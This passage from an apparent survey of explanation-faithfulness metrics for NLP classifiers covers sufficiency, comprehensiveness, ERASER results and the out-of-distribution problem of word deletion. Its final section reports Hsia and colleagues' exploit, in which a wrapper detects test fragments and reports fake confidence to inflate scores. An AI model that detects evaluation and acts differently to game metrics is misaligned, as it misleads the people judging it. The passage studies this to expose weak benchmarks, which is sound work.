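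A simple model makes the pattern exact. Suppose a highlight has k important words, each leaves it with probability r, and the classifier is either certain or has no idea. The expected scores are then:

| | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Any one word is enough | 1 − rᵏ | (1 − r)ᵏ |
| All k words are needed | (1 − r)ᵏ | 1 − rᵏ |

For three words, with half of them removed on average, the values are 0.875 and 0.125 in the first row and 0.125 and 0.875 in the second.

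As words were removed, RoBERTa's sufficiency on SST fell slowly and its comprehensiveness fell fast, which suggests that the words are redundant. This fits the flattening rule, which keeps every phrase with strong sentiment. On e-SNLI and MultiRC, sufficiency fell fast and comprehensiveness mostly fell slowly, which suggests that the words depend on each other, as expected for these two tasks. On MultiRC, however, removing single words also breaks up the sentences, so some of the fall may come from damaged grammar.

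Carton and colleagues also treated the curves as a test for irrelevant words in the highlights, which they expected to make both curves fall more slowly. The simple model does not support this expectation. They removed a share of the highlight rather than a fixed number of words, so an important word is equally likely to be removed whether the highlight has two irrelevant words or twenty.

Because of these differences, the same recall can describe a good explanation on SST and a bad one on e-SNLI. If an SST explanation marks only one of three highlighted words, that word may have been enough for the classifier's prediction. An e-SNLI explanation that misses one of two highlighted words may leave out the reason altogether.

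### When agreement and faithfulness rank methods differently

ERASER's results show that the saliency method that best matches human highlights is not always the most faithful. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words with each method, kept or deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and averaged the changes in the classifier's output. Agreement is the same precision-recall score as before, and sufficiency is used as they define it.

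| | Agreement | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MultiRC** | | | |
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradient | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |
| **e-SNLI** | | | |
| Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

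On MultiRC, the methods rank in opposite orders by agreement with people and by comprehensiveness. Attention agrees best, but deleting its top words changed the output barely more than deleting random words did. Deleting LIME's top words had about six times the effect, although LIME agrees least. One possible reason is that LIME's top words were often in the candidate answer and not in the passage. LIME's negative sufficiency means the classifier was on average more confident with only LIME's words than with the full text.

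On e-SNLI, LIME does best on all three measures, so agreement and faithfulness do not always conflict. Attention again does barely better than random scores on comprehensiveness, and it does worse than them on sufficiency.

LIME has an advantage in this comparison because it works by deleting words, much as the test does. Even after converting between the definitions, the e-SNLI sufficiency values look worse than Carton and colleagues' 0.77 would suggest. This is partly because the average includes very small selections, such as 5% of the words, which is only one word in a 21-word pair.

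Faithfulness rankings can also change with the test, as the conflicting results for self-extracted highlights showed. Sun notes that results vary across tasks and models as well, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

### Deletion creates unnatural text

Deleting "sits" and "laying" from the couch pair changes the hypothesis to "The man is down on the couch". Keeping only those two words leaves almost no text. A classifier trained on full sentences was given no such input in training, so its response may have little to do with what it learned.

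Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that an explanation's scores are misleading when they come from inputs unlike the classifier's training data. Suppose BERT learns sentiment from single words, and an evaluator then tests an explanation by replacing a word with BERT's mask token. The classifier never saw the mask token during this training, so its output depends largely on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but this explanation would also reflect those arbitrary factors.

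One possible defense of the tests is that if deleting a word lowers this classifier's confidence, the deletion caused the fall, however strange the text. Hase and colleagues accept this but argue that the fall may not give users the kind of information about the classifier that they think they are getting.

They compared five ways of removing words: deleting them, replacing them with the mask token, setting their vectors to zero, blocking attention to them, and averaging over replacements suggested by a language model. They removed the same random words each way and recorded the loss of accuracy. Mask tokens and blocked attention reduced accuracy least. On a two-class version of SST, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa's was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention. Carton and colleagues used deletion with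 RoBERTa, so some of the loss they measured on SST may come from the method of removal. However, Kamp and colleagues got similar sufficiency scores from deletion and masking.

Hase and colleagues' own solution is to train the classifier on fragments as well as full texts, by adding a copy of each training text with most of its words removed at random and its label unchanged. This made classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on fragments. According to the paper's supplement, it lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points.

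They then scored several explanation methods on standard classifiers and on classifiers with this extra training. Besides LIME and Integrated Gradients, the table includes random search, which tries up to 1,000 random selections and keeps the best-scoring one, and local search, which improves selections step by step. The values are in percentage points.

| | Sufficiency (lower is better), standard | With extra training | Comprehensiveness, standard | With extra training |
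|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SNLI** | | | | |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| **MultiRC** | | | | |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.2 | 4.7 | 15.5 | 11.8 |
| LIME | −5.2 | −5.9 | 39.8 | 28.6 |
| Random search | −7.4 | −6.0 | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| Local search | −10.2 | −9.8 | 40.0 | 27.0 |

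On standard SNLI classifiers, random search found selections of 5% to 50% of the words that on average lost none of the classifier's confidence. On classifiers with extra training, the selections it found lost 15 points. So some of the selections that seemed sufficient were probably fragments on which a classifier without that training happened to be confident. The training also reduced LIME's lead over Integrated Gradients in sufficiency on SNLI from 24 points to 6.

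The extra training is useful for anyone building a classifier, but because it produces a different classifier, it can't help explain a model that is already in use.

Muscato and colleagues weaken words instead of removing them. If a word has a saliency score of 0.7, the comprehensiveness test multiplies its vector by 0.3 and the sufficiency test multiplies it by 0.7. This avoids choosing a cut-off, but classifiers aren't trained on weakened words, just as they aren't trained on text with words removed.

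### Inflating the scores

Fragments look so different from full texts that a system can detect when it is being tested. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) exploited this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* by wrapping a classifier in a second model that detects three kinds of input. The system returns the original classifier's prediction for a full text. It reports complete confidence in the matching label if only an explanation's words are left, and zero confidence in that label if those words are missing.

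The system's answers and explanations for real texts stay almost the same, but its scores change. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness rose from 0.28 to 0.68 for attention, from 0.31 to 0.77 for LIME and from 0.10 to 0.75 for randomly chosen words. Randomly chosen words therefore scored more than twice as high on MultiRC with the wrapped classifier as LIME's explanations did with the original one.

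Hsia and colleagues define sufficiency as p(E) − p(x), so that higher is better. Adding comprehensiveness gives

$$\big[p(E) - p(x)\big] + \big[p(x) - p(x \setminus E)\big] = p(E) - p(x \setminus E)$$

The classifier's output on the full text cancels out, so the combined score depends only on its output on two fragments that users would not normally submit.

Evaluating explanations with a separate model does not prevent this kind of manipulation. Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, which trains a second classifier on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can recover the label from an explanation. They built each explanation from the ten words in a film review most typical of the predicted label, using nothing else from the original classifier. The second classifier recovered the label 83.7% of the time, enough to pass the test.

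ERASER and the study by Carton and colleagues used unwrapped classifiers, so this exploit does not explain their results. It matters more when developers tune a system to score well on faithfulness, because the score can then improve while the explanations stay the same.
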